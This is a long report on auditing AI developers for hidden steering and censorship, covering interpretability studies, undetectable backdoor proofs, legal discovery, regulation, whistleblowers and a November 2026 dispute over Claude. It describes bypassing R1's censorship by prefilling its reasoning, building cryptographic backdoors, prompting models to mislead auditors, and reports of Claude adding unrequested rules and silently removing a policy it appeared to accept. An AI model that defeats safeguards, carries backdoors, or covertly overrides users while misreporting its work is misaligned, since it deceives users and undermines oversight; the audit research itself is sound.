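Naseh and colleagues got past R1's censorship by prefilling its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking". If the model still skipped its reasoning, they repeated the phrase. R1 then reasoned and answered in 97.86% of cases.

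Casademunt and colleagues tested whether censored models hold the facts they leave out. They wrote 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B often gave false answers, and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of those facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it gave 73%. Those examples did not contain the facts, so the model must already have held them.

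Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that almost any further training may weaken the censorship. Two methods that don't change the weights also worked well, including on the three leading models. One had the model continue plain text containing a passage that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one. The other put 16 questions with truthful answers earlier in the conversation. No method removed every falsehood, and having the model write the user's turn, which worked well in AuditBench, made the answers less honest here.

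The censored models were also surprisingly good at detecting their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer, presented as another model's work, and asked it to check the answer, it did almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Linear probes, which need much less compute, did nearly as well on one of the two Qwen models but worse on the other. Sparse autoencoders helped little, because most of their features reflected the words in the text.

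Changing the activations gives stronger evidence of a mechanism. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that removing a single direction associated with political sensitivity ended the censorship in most of the models tested and produced accurate answers. One model instead described the wrong historical events, so an auditor cannot assume that a model's answers after such a change reveal the information that was being concealed.

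Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to find a feature in Qwen3-8B that had no counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening it made Qwen produce Communist Party propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen more truthful about Tiananmen. The feature appeared every time they retrained the crosscoder, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Hong Kong, did not always appear. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. They make no claim about whether deliberate training or ordinary data produced any of these features, and the method can locate a bias without showing that the developer chose it.

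In all these studies, the censored subjects are well known and the true answers are public, an advantage that an auditor of commercial steering would lack. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reduces the need to know the subjects in advance by using prefilling to make a model list the topics it avoids. In a test with a known list of 36 forbidden topics, the program found 31 using 1,000 prompts.

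Censorship may also affect work that is not about politics. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. For the customer, the effect would resemble a hidden refusal. The finding does not show that DeepSeek intended this, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could plausibly disturb its other work unintentionally.

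#### Downloaded copies and hosted services

Researchers had mostly seen this kind of censorship in web chatbots, where a filter could explain it. Naseh and colleagues showed that R1's censorship persisted in a downloaded copy, which comes without such a filter, so at least part of it was in the weights. Hosted services can add further censorship. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a cloud API returned error codes for sensitive questions to Qwen3 Max, which suggests that a filter stopped the questions before they reached the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell where a closed model's own behaviour ends and external filtering begins.

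Models derived from a censored model may behave differently from it. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing models on R1's answers, and they censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions that R1 always censored. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it described "internment-type facilities".

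Censorship can still be easy to pass on. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. A developer that wanted to pass a bias on to its smaller models could do so with very little extra training data.

Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, can restore censorship that had been removed. Rager and colleagues found that an "uncensored" version of a DeepSeek model, released by the company Perplexity, gave party-aligned refusals again after it was quantized. An auditor should therefore examine the exact file that customers run. The auditor should also test it in the languages they use, because NIST, the American standards agency, found the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but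 relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not find everything. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One method of building a backdoor works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the output that the developer wants. If the signatures are secure, an auditor with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, cannot find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would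 require forging a signature. The method does not hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights and recognises the checking mechanism.

Another construction withstands examination of the weights, but only for a much simpler kind of model. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers that stay fixed afterwards. A dishonest developer can draw them from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can then change the model's output by making a small change to the input. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the model from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features and assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. It does not cover large language models, whose developers adjust nearly all the weights during training.

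These backdoors also need an input prepared with the key. An ordinary shopper asking about dishwashers would never produce one, so the developer would have to add the signal in the serving layer. The weights could then pass every test, but an investigator with access to the servers could still find the code that altered the shopper's question.

A developer may not need cryptography to defeat today's methods. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that models given suitable prompts can lead auditors to confident wrong conclusions, whether the audit is black-box or white-box. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training models against white-box detectors, although earlier research had shown that such training can work. A real developer would not be bound by that rule and could run every published probe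 on its model before release.

A developer that builds deception into its model could not prepare for detection methods that do not exist yet. Once it releases the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so auditors can re-examine them years later with better tools. They can do the same with a closed model only if someone with legal power has preserved the weights.

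## Obtaining internal records through law and insiders

Courts and regulators can order a developer to hand over much more than its weights, and employees can report things that no outsider would know to ask for. An outside test may suggest that an assistant favours Brand A, but an internal record can show who wrote the instruction to favour it and when. An auditor without legal powers usually gets such records by working with someone who is entitled to them, such as a regulator or a customer who sues.

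### The records worth asking for

| Record | What it can establish | What to request with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated system prompts | Which instructions the model had when it wrote a given answer | The revision history, with authors, reviewers and the users who got each version |
| Training instructions and reward criteria | Whether the developer rewarded the suspected behaviour | Earlier drafts and a sample of graded answers |
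| Training data | Whether examples taught the behaviour | A record of how staff made the data, since the examples may look harmless |
| Routing and filter rules | Which requests went to a weaker model or lost some of their sources | Steering vectors, add-ons and error rates from internal tests |
| Advertising contracts | Who paid, for what, and from which date | Invoices and the performance reports that the advertiser received |
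| Internal messages | Who proposed the behaviour, who knew about it and what reasons they gave | Names of projects, test sets and results pages |
| Logs of affected conversations | How many users got altered answers, and what they read | The model, prompt version and filter flags for each answer |

No single record is likely to be enough to show deception, but dates can connect several. Suppose Brand A's contract began on 1 March, an engineer added a line about dishwashers to the prompt on 3 March, and recommendations of Brand A in the logs rose from 20% to 30% the same day. That sequence would be very hard to explain innocently. If recommendations had already risen in January, the contract would explain much less.

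Some of these records exist outside the company. The advertiser has its own copy of the contract, and a firm that hires people to grade answers has the grading instructions. These copies are useful because the developer can't edit or delete them.

### Discovery in American civil suits

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony. Only a party to the suit can use it, so an auditor needs a plaintiff who has a claim, such as a customer who relied on a biased answer or a rival manufacturer whose dishwashers the assistant played down. The auditor can then work for the plaintiff as an expert witness.

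To reach discovery, a plaintiff needs more than suspicion. The complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible, and a fraud claim must specify who misled whom, when and how. Judges often postpone discovery until they have decided whether to dismiss the suit. A matched-pair test or a recovered system prompt is especially valuable at this point because it can be enough to prevent dismissal even if it would not be enough to win. Some customers will never reach this stage because the terms of service require private arbitration, where the parties usually exchange fewer documents.

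Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor should favour a plaintiff who alleges hidden steering, because the developer alone holds most of the evidence.

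Judges protect confidential material with a protective order, which commonly restricts the most sensitive files to the other side's lawyers and approved experts. Experts typically read source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a limited number of pages. An expert might learn how an assistant ranks dishwashers but be forbidden to tell anyone outside the case. The public finds out only if the material comes up at trial or in a filing that the judge unseals.

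Plaintiffs can also subpoena advertisers, contractors and other outsiders. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records. A letter from the plaintiff's lawyer listing those records makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know it had to keep them. But the letter also reveals the suspicion, so the auditor should finish testing before the lawyer sends it.

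### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers later joined. Much of the suit has concerned internal records, which could also be evidence in a case about deception. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it compressed old conversations for storage and could search only a few details, such as the date, without decompressing them. The publishers then proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. In October 2025 they demanded the whole sample, while OpenAI offered only the conversations that matched agreed search terms. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying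 details removed.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was disproportionate. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in early January 2026, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. The ruling came 20 months after the first request.

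In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She also ordered it to hand over portions of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. The publishers had learned of the journal through Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In the same order, Wang found that the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared.

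In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of two years of "misrepresentations" about its ability to search its training data and logs, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports their specific claims. The publishers say the same employee's testimony in April revealed that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their journalism. They also say that before the lawsuit began, OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations and used them to measure copying. And they allege that it deleted billions of ChatGPT's answers despite an order to preserve them. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

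If the allegations are right, the most useful record was the company's own internal measurement, which the publishers could not request by name because they did not know it existed. Before negotiating over a sample, plaintiffs can reduce this problem by questioning a company representative about which tests and datasets exist.

In the New York Times copyright case against OpenAI, discovery eventually produced messages in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). In early November 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

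#### Asking for logs in a steering case

Search terms would work much less well for hidden steering than for copied articles. A search for "Brand A" would find answers that recommend it but miss answers that should have mentioned Brand B and did not. It would also give the plaintiff no neutral answers for comparison. A random sample of all conversations about dishwashers would be better.

A large sample also includes rare behaviour. If a hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic expected for Claude Fable 5, 20 million random conversations would include about 6,000 affected ones. But the text alone would probably not identify them, so the demand also has to cover the filter flags.

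Removing identifying details from the logs can also remove the condition that activates the deception. If the assistant steers only paying customers in Germany, logs without the country and subscription plan would show a weak average effect with no apparent cause. The parties could agree to keep such broad categories while deleting names and addresses. The logs should start before the developer learned of the suspicion, for the same reason that the publishers wanted conversations from before OpenAI's filter.

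### Orders from American regulators

The FTC can demand records before anyone has sued. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. The FTC needs only reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The company normally has 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

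Anyone can send the FTC a complaint with test results attached, but the FTC doesn't have to investigate. It generally keeps the records it collects confidential, so an auditor whose complaint prompted an investigation may learn nothing until the FTC announces a case or a settlement. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots.

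State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He asked for internal records on whether the companies had suppressed sources to produce a curated answer. This came very close to asking about deception intended by the developer, but the request was based on a few answers to one question, which by the standards of a matched-pair test are almost no evidence of what a developer chose.

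A low threshold for demanding records lets a regulator act quickly on real deception, but it also lets an official pressure a company over opinions the official dislikes. Courts provide some protection. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand for records against Media Matters, a group that had criticised X, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism.

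Most American deception cases about AI have concerned what a company said about its product. The FTC, for example, acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. In a 2023 demand that the press published, the FTC asked OpenAI about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. No American regulator appears to have published a finding that a developer secretly steered its model's answers. Investigations are usually confidential, so one could be under way.

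### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could only engage informally with developers until 2 August 2026, but has been able to compel them since then.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or investigate serious risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide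 annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they fall short. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the Office to focus first on issues common to all developers, such as safety and security. No formal request under either article appears to have concerned hidden steering so far, though the Office does not have to announce its requests.

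The AI Act also covers commercial steering poorly. Its new transparency rules require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but not that a sponsor has influenced the answer. The Act does ban deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A model that secretly pushed people towards ruinous loans might meet that threshold, but one that steered them towards a worse dishwasher probably would not.

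The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that lets any person or company report AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model. Businesses that build on someone else's model can report that model's developer through a separate channel.

European consumer law fits paid recommendations better. It prohibits undisclosed advertising in editorial content and undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results, although a court would have to decide how far these rules apply to a chatbot's answers. National authorities enforce the rules and can demand documents. In 2025, Italy's competition authority used consumer law to investigate whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could make things up, but the investigation did not concern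 steering.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission further powers over online platforms and search engines that it has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can request information, inspect premises, and order a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them. In January 2025 it required X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, and to preserve documents about future changes for the rest of the year. A similar order would be useful against a developer that could otherwise change a prompt and discard the old one.

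The Commission has used this law in a deception case, but not one about a language model. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's paid blue check marks misled users about which accounts X had verified. The Commission's investigation of X over the Grok chatbot, opened in January 2026, concerned sexually explicit images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

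### Employees and contractors

An insider can identify the right record to demand, which outsiders usually can't do. For example, someone who has seen the results page for "Project Dishwasher" does not need to take a copy. If they tell a regulator the page's name, its date and who approved it, the regulator can demand that exact page.

Speaking out can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

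#### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), these companies may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks. The law also requires the larger companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. As of late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to exceed the computing threshold.

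Hidden steering would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law mentions deception only where a model deceives its developer. A preference for Brand A would not qualify, but a secret loyalty might if it could lead a model to carry out a major cyberattack without human oversight.

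An older California law is more useful here. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to correct it. An engineer who believes that undisclosed sponsorship breaks consumer-protection law can rely on it. But the engineer has to judge whether the practice is unlawful or only unethical, which is hard while the FTC's rules for AI are still developing.

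LawAI points out that the law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. This is a serious gap for detecting hidden steering, since contractors who grade answers may be the first to see an instruction to reward the wrong ones. LawAI also doubts that the maximum state fine of $10,000 for retaliation will deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue.

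#### Federal and European protection

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect contractors and former staff, as well as employees, who report any violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. Federal law bans deceptive practices, so a report of hidden steering would be covered if the person reasonably believed that the steering met the FTC's test for deception. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

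In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues compared them in August.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving the same file to a journalist or an academic. Neither the Californian laws nor Grassley's bill lists the press among the protected recipients. An auditor who hears from an employee should therefore suggest that the employee see a lawyer before sending anything.

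People who work with AI developers in Europe can report possible violations of the AI Act to the AI Office through a confidential online tool. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers breaches of consumer law, which fits paid recommendations better. The directive protects contractors as well as employees, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for instance after the authorities fail to act on a report.

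### How investigators caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how outside tests, official pressure and an insider can together expose deception. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in laboratory tests.

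The BMW served the same purpose as a comparison model, because it showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road. But the engineers could not tell why the Volkswagens failed. When they published their results in May 2014, a technical fault was still a reasonable explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and even recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem.

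California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the excess pollution. In August a Volkswagen employee disobeyed superiors and told the Californian officials about the software, according to facts Volkswagen later accepted in its criminal case. The company formally admitted the deception on 3 September 2015, 16 months after the engineers published.

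The regulators had approved the cars for years using laboratory tests, so their powers were of little use until engineers measured the cars on the road. The engineers could not have forced Volkswagen to explain the results, which it did under the threat of losing a year's sales.

Chatbot developers in the United States do not generally need such approval, so American regulators cannot make an equivalent threat. The closest European equivalent is the AI Office's power to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Large customers, such as government agencies and banks, can also refuse to renew a contract unless the developer answers their questions, and can include a right to inspect records in the next one.

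The evidence against Volkswagen also lasted longer than it would for a chatbot. Hundreds of thousands of American cars still contained the software when the company confessed, and researchers later found the relevant code in copies of it. A chatbot's developer could remove a steering rule from its servers overnight, so early demands to preserve records matter much more.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

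Privacy is the hardest of the developers' objections to answer, because the people whose conversations could be disclosed are not parties to the case. OpenAI points out in its brief that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters and ask about their immigration status, and that removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. OpenAI also notes that the Times itself claimed a journalist's privilege over logs from one of its AI tools.

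The publishers responded mainly by citing a case in which a court had ordered Anthropic to produce a whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, so the court never had to weigh the users' privacy. Judge Wang nonetheless faulted OpenAI for not explaining why removing identifying details and restricting access would be inadequate.

A steering case can often proceed with less disclosure. An independent expert could run agreed counts on the developer's servers, such as how often each brand came first, and read only a small random sample of conversations. The expert should write or check the counting program, since a dishonest developer could exclude the affected conversations. Users can also export their chats and donate them to an auditor, though volunteers may not be typical of all users.

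Developers also object that prompts, reward criteria and filter rules are trade secrets. A court can address this with a protective order, even when the plaintiff is a competitor, and can narrow the demand to the instructions that mention sponsors and the history of those instructions.

Disclosing filter rules under a court order still carries a security risk, because each additional copy could leak and help attackers. But for most questions about deception, an investigator needs to know a filter's purpose, who approved it, how many people it affected and what they were told. The developer can usually disclose this without revealing the exact wording that triggers the filter. If the wording is in dispute, experts can examine it on the developer's premises.

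### The auditor's legal risk

Many of the methods that work best when a developer does not cooperate may break its terms of service. These terms often forbid automated data collection and attempts to extract hidden instructions or bypass usage limits or safeguards. The most likely penalty is a closed account. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform. A company can also sue for breach of contract.

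The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that researchers who planned to open false accounts on job sites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms.

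These rulings make prosecution unlikely for an auditor who asks a public chatbot about dishwashers from several accounts. The risk rises if the company has blocked the auditor and sent a letter telling them to stop. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after such a letter. Bypassing a password or entering a private server is legally much riskier than asking a chatbot for its prompt.

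Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But the policy defines such research as the search for security flaws, and it is unclear whether a hidden preference for a sponsor counts as one. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI bias research from the rules against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which those rules do not control. Other countries' laws differ, so a team that works across borders needs legal advice in each country.

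Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Developers would also promise not to close these researchers' accounts, and an independent body such as a university would help decide who qualifies for this protection.

These commitments would help honest developers find their own mistakes, but they protect auditors less well when the developer is the suspect. The company may dispute that hostile research was done in good faith. If researchers have to register their accounts with the company, it can serve honest answers to those accounts. If they have to report a finding long before they publish, the company has time to remove the behaviour and deny it ever existed. A safe harbour for this kind of work would therefore need an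 outside body that keeps researchers' accounts secret from the company until the audit is over, and can then confirm that the accounts belonged to approved researchers.

A legal right to internal records would be stronger than a company's promise. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some internal data from the largest platforms to study serious risks to the public. Part of X's fine in 2025 was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Chatbot auditors have the right to internal data only if the chatbot is part of a service that the European Commission has designated under the Act.

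## Deciding whether the developer intended the behaviour

An internal record can settle why a model behaves as it does, but most auditors never see one. They can confirm an effect, such as a ten-point preference for Brand A, but have to infer its cause from the outside. At least five causes other than a deliberate policy can produce the same answers.

### Six explanations for one effect

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
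|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | An instruction, contract or reward rule that predates the effect | The effect costs the developer as much as it costs users |
| Side effect of training | The effect grows gradually across saved versions of the model, or appears when someone else repeats similar training | Training examples that teach exactly this behaviour |
| Excessive caution | The effect follows ethically sensitive subjects, and the model's working notes express doubts | The effect also appears on harmless tasks that threaten the developer's business |
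| Software fault | The effect starts and stops with a software release and hits unrelated subjects | The effect follows the meaning of the request, or persists in downloaded weights |
| Outside poisoning | Investigators trace the behaviour to planted documents, and an outsider benefits | The same behaviour comes from the developer's own instructions |
| An employee acting alone | The edit history shows one author who bypassed review | Managers knew, or the company measured the results |

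Much of the evidence in the table is available only inside the company. An outsider can check which subjects trigger the effect, when it began and whether it persists in downloaded weights. These checks can often rule out a software fault, but they seldom show whether the behaviour is a deliberate policy or a side effect.

A software fault can look like deliberate targeting. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one, so some users got worse answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. An auditor who compared two accounts might have concluded that Anthropic was punishing one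 of them. Testing both accounts on a range of subjects would have shown that the affected account got worse answers whatever the subject.

Even if a side effect began as an accident, a developer that has measured it and decided to leave it in place without telling users has chosen to keep misleading them. An auditor who has saved the evidence can therefore report the effect to the company and keep a dated copy of the report. If the effect is still there six months later and users still do not know, the company can no longer claim that it was unaware.

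### The complaints about Claude in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Pietro Schirano, an AI developer whose LinkedIn page lists past contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X on 24 November that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool that hands Claude's work to models from OpenAI or Google instead. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Reddit thread in which many users reported the same experience and suspected Anthropic of holding back competitors.

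The dating company Keeper was building filters for race and IQ. Its founder and chief executive, Jake Kozloski, wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He posted timestamped records as proof. Pearl reads them as showing that the agent made a rule for itself that contradicted Keeper's request, appeared to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal.

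A third developer, who posts as Astropulse, compared two image models trained on his own artwork, one built with Claude after 24,000 training steps and one built with Google's rival model, Gemini Neon, after 4,000. He then had Neon audit his other projects (Sanjit, 2026, *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects*). Astropulse reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that removing its changes made the software run 1.6 times faster.

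The speed-up is the best part of this evidence, because anyone with both versions of the code could check it. But it shows only that the code was slow, not that anyone slowed it down on purpose, since a second programmer can often speed up the first one's work. The image comparison has one project on each side, so different settings or luck could explain the result. Neon's judgement may also be unreliable, because its maker competes with Anthropic, language models can favour their own maker's products, and an auditing model that expects to find something hidden often reports something that is not there.

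A fair test would hide who wrote each piece of code. Neon would review projects by Claude, by other models and by people, some containing faults that the researchers had planted. If Neon also reports sabotage in a third of the human code, its report of sabotage by Claude is weak evidence. Claude should review the same projects, including code by Neon.

#### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied to Schirano the next day that Anthropic does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. His example was kernel work, writing the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. He said the limited skills were roughly at the level of Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. On 27 November he added that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He wrote that some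 reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. Users can ask it to review and remove those rules, and Anthropic was working to reduce the problem.

The two denials cover different ways a developer could interfere. The first rules out filters, hidden prompts and steering vectors aimed at AI research, such as those Anthropic announced for Fable 5 in June and withdrew within days. The second rules out training the model to sabotage work, although the admission about kernel work means that the model was trained to be weaker at it. A model weakened in this way still does its best, whereas a sabotaging model performs below its ability.

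The limit may have removed much of an improvement in AI research ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the model at or slightly above Mythos 5.1, from the previous generation, in this ability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If METR tested the model before Anthropic applied the limit, customers got a noticeably weaker research assistant than Anthropic had built.

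If Anthropic told users about the limit, they can hardly call it a hidden refusal. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) contrasts the hidden limit of June with "a disclosed one in November". It also cites the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A model that often gives up early will abandon many projects, and their owners may well suspect sabotage. But the figure does not show why the model quits, and the training limit could be part of the reason.

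Kozloski's complaint fits overcaution better than a plan to hold back competitors, because Anthropic does not run a dating service. But his records seem to show something worse than overcaution. Claude could have openly refused to build a race filter, and many people would have approved. If the records are accurate, it instead pretended to comply, which misled Keeper about Keeper's own product. That would be a hidden refusal by the model, and it would be deception by Anthropic only if Anthropic had chosen to hide the refusal. Nobody has produced evidence that it did.

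### Why a confession proves little

Schirano says that Claude, when confronted, will admit it made a mistake. Language models often agree with accusations, so an admission like this isn't proof, although many users treat it as such. The model may also be repeating what people wrote about the June safeguards.

Models have limited knowledge of their own workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A model asked why it left a bug in a program may likewise give a conventional explanation instead of the actual reason.

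A model can report its developer's intentions only if they appear in its training data or in the text it is reading. Even perfect insight into its own calculations would not reveal what the developer's managers had discussed.

An auditor can calculate how little a confession adds. Suppose a model built to sabotage admits it 80% of the time under accusation, and an innocent model 70% of the time, which is how often Lamerton and Roger's smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers to an insistent auditor. If the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, a confession raises it to

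0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 11%

The auditor can measure the second rate for the model in question by accusing it of sabotaging code whose faults are known to be accidental and counting how often it confesses.

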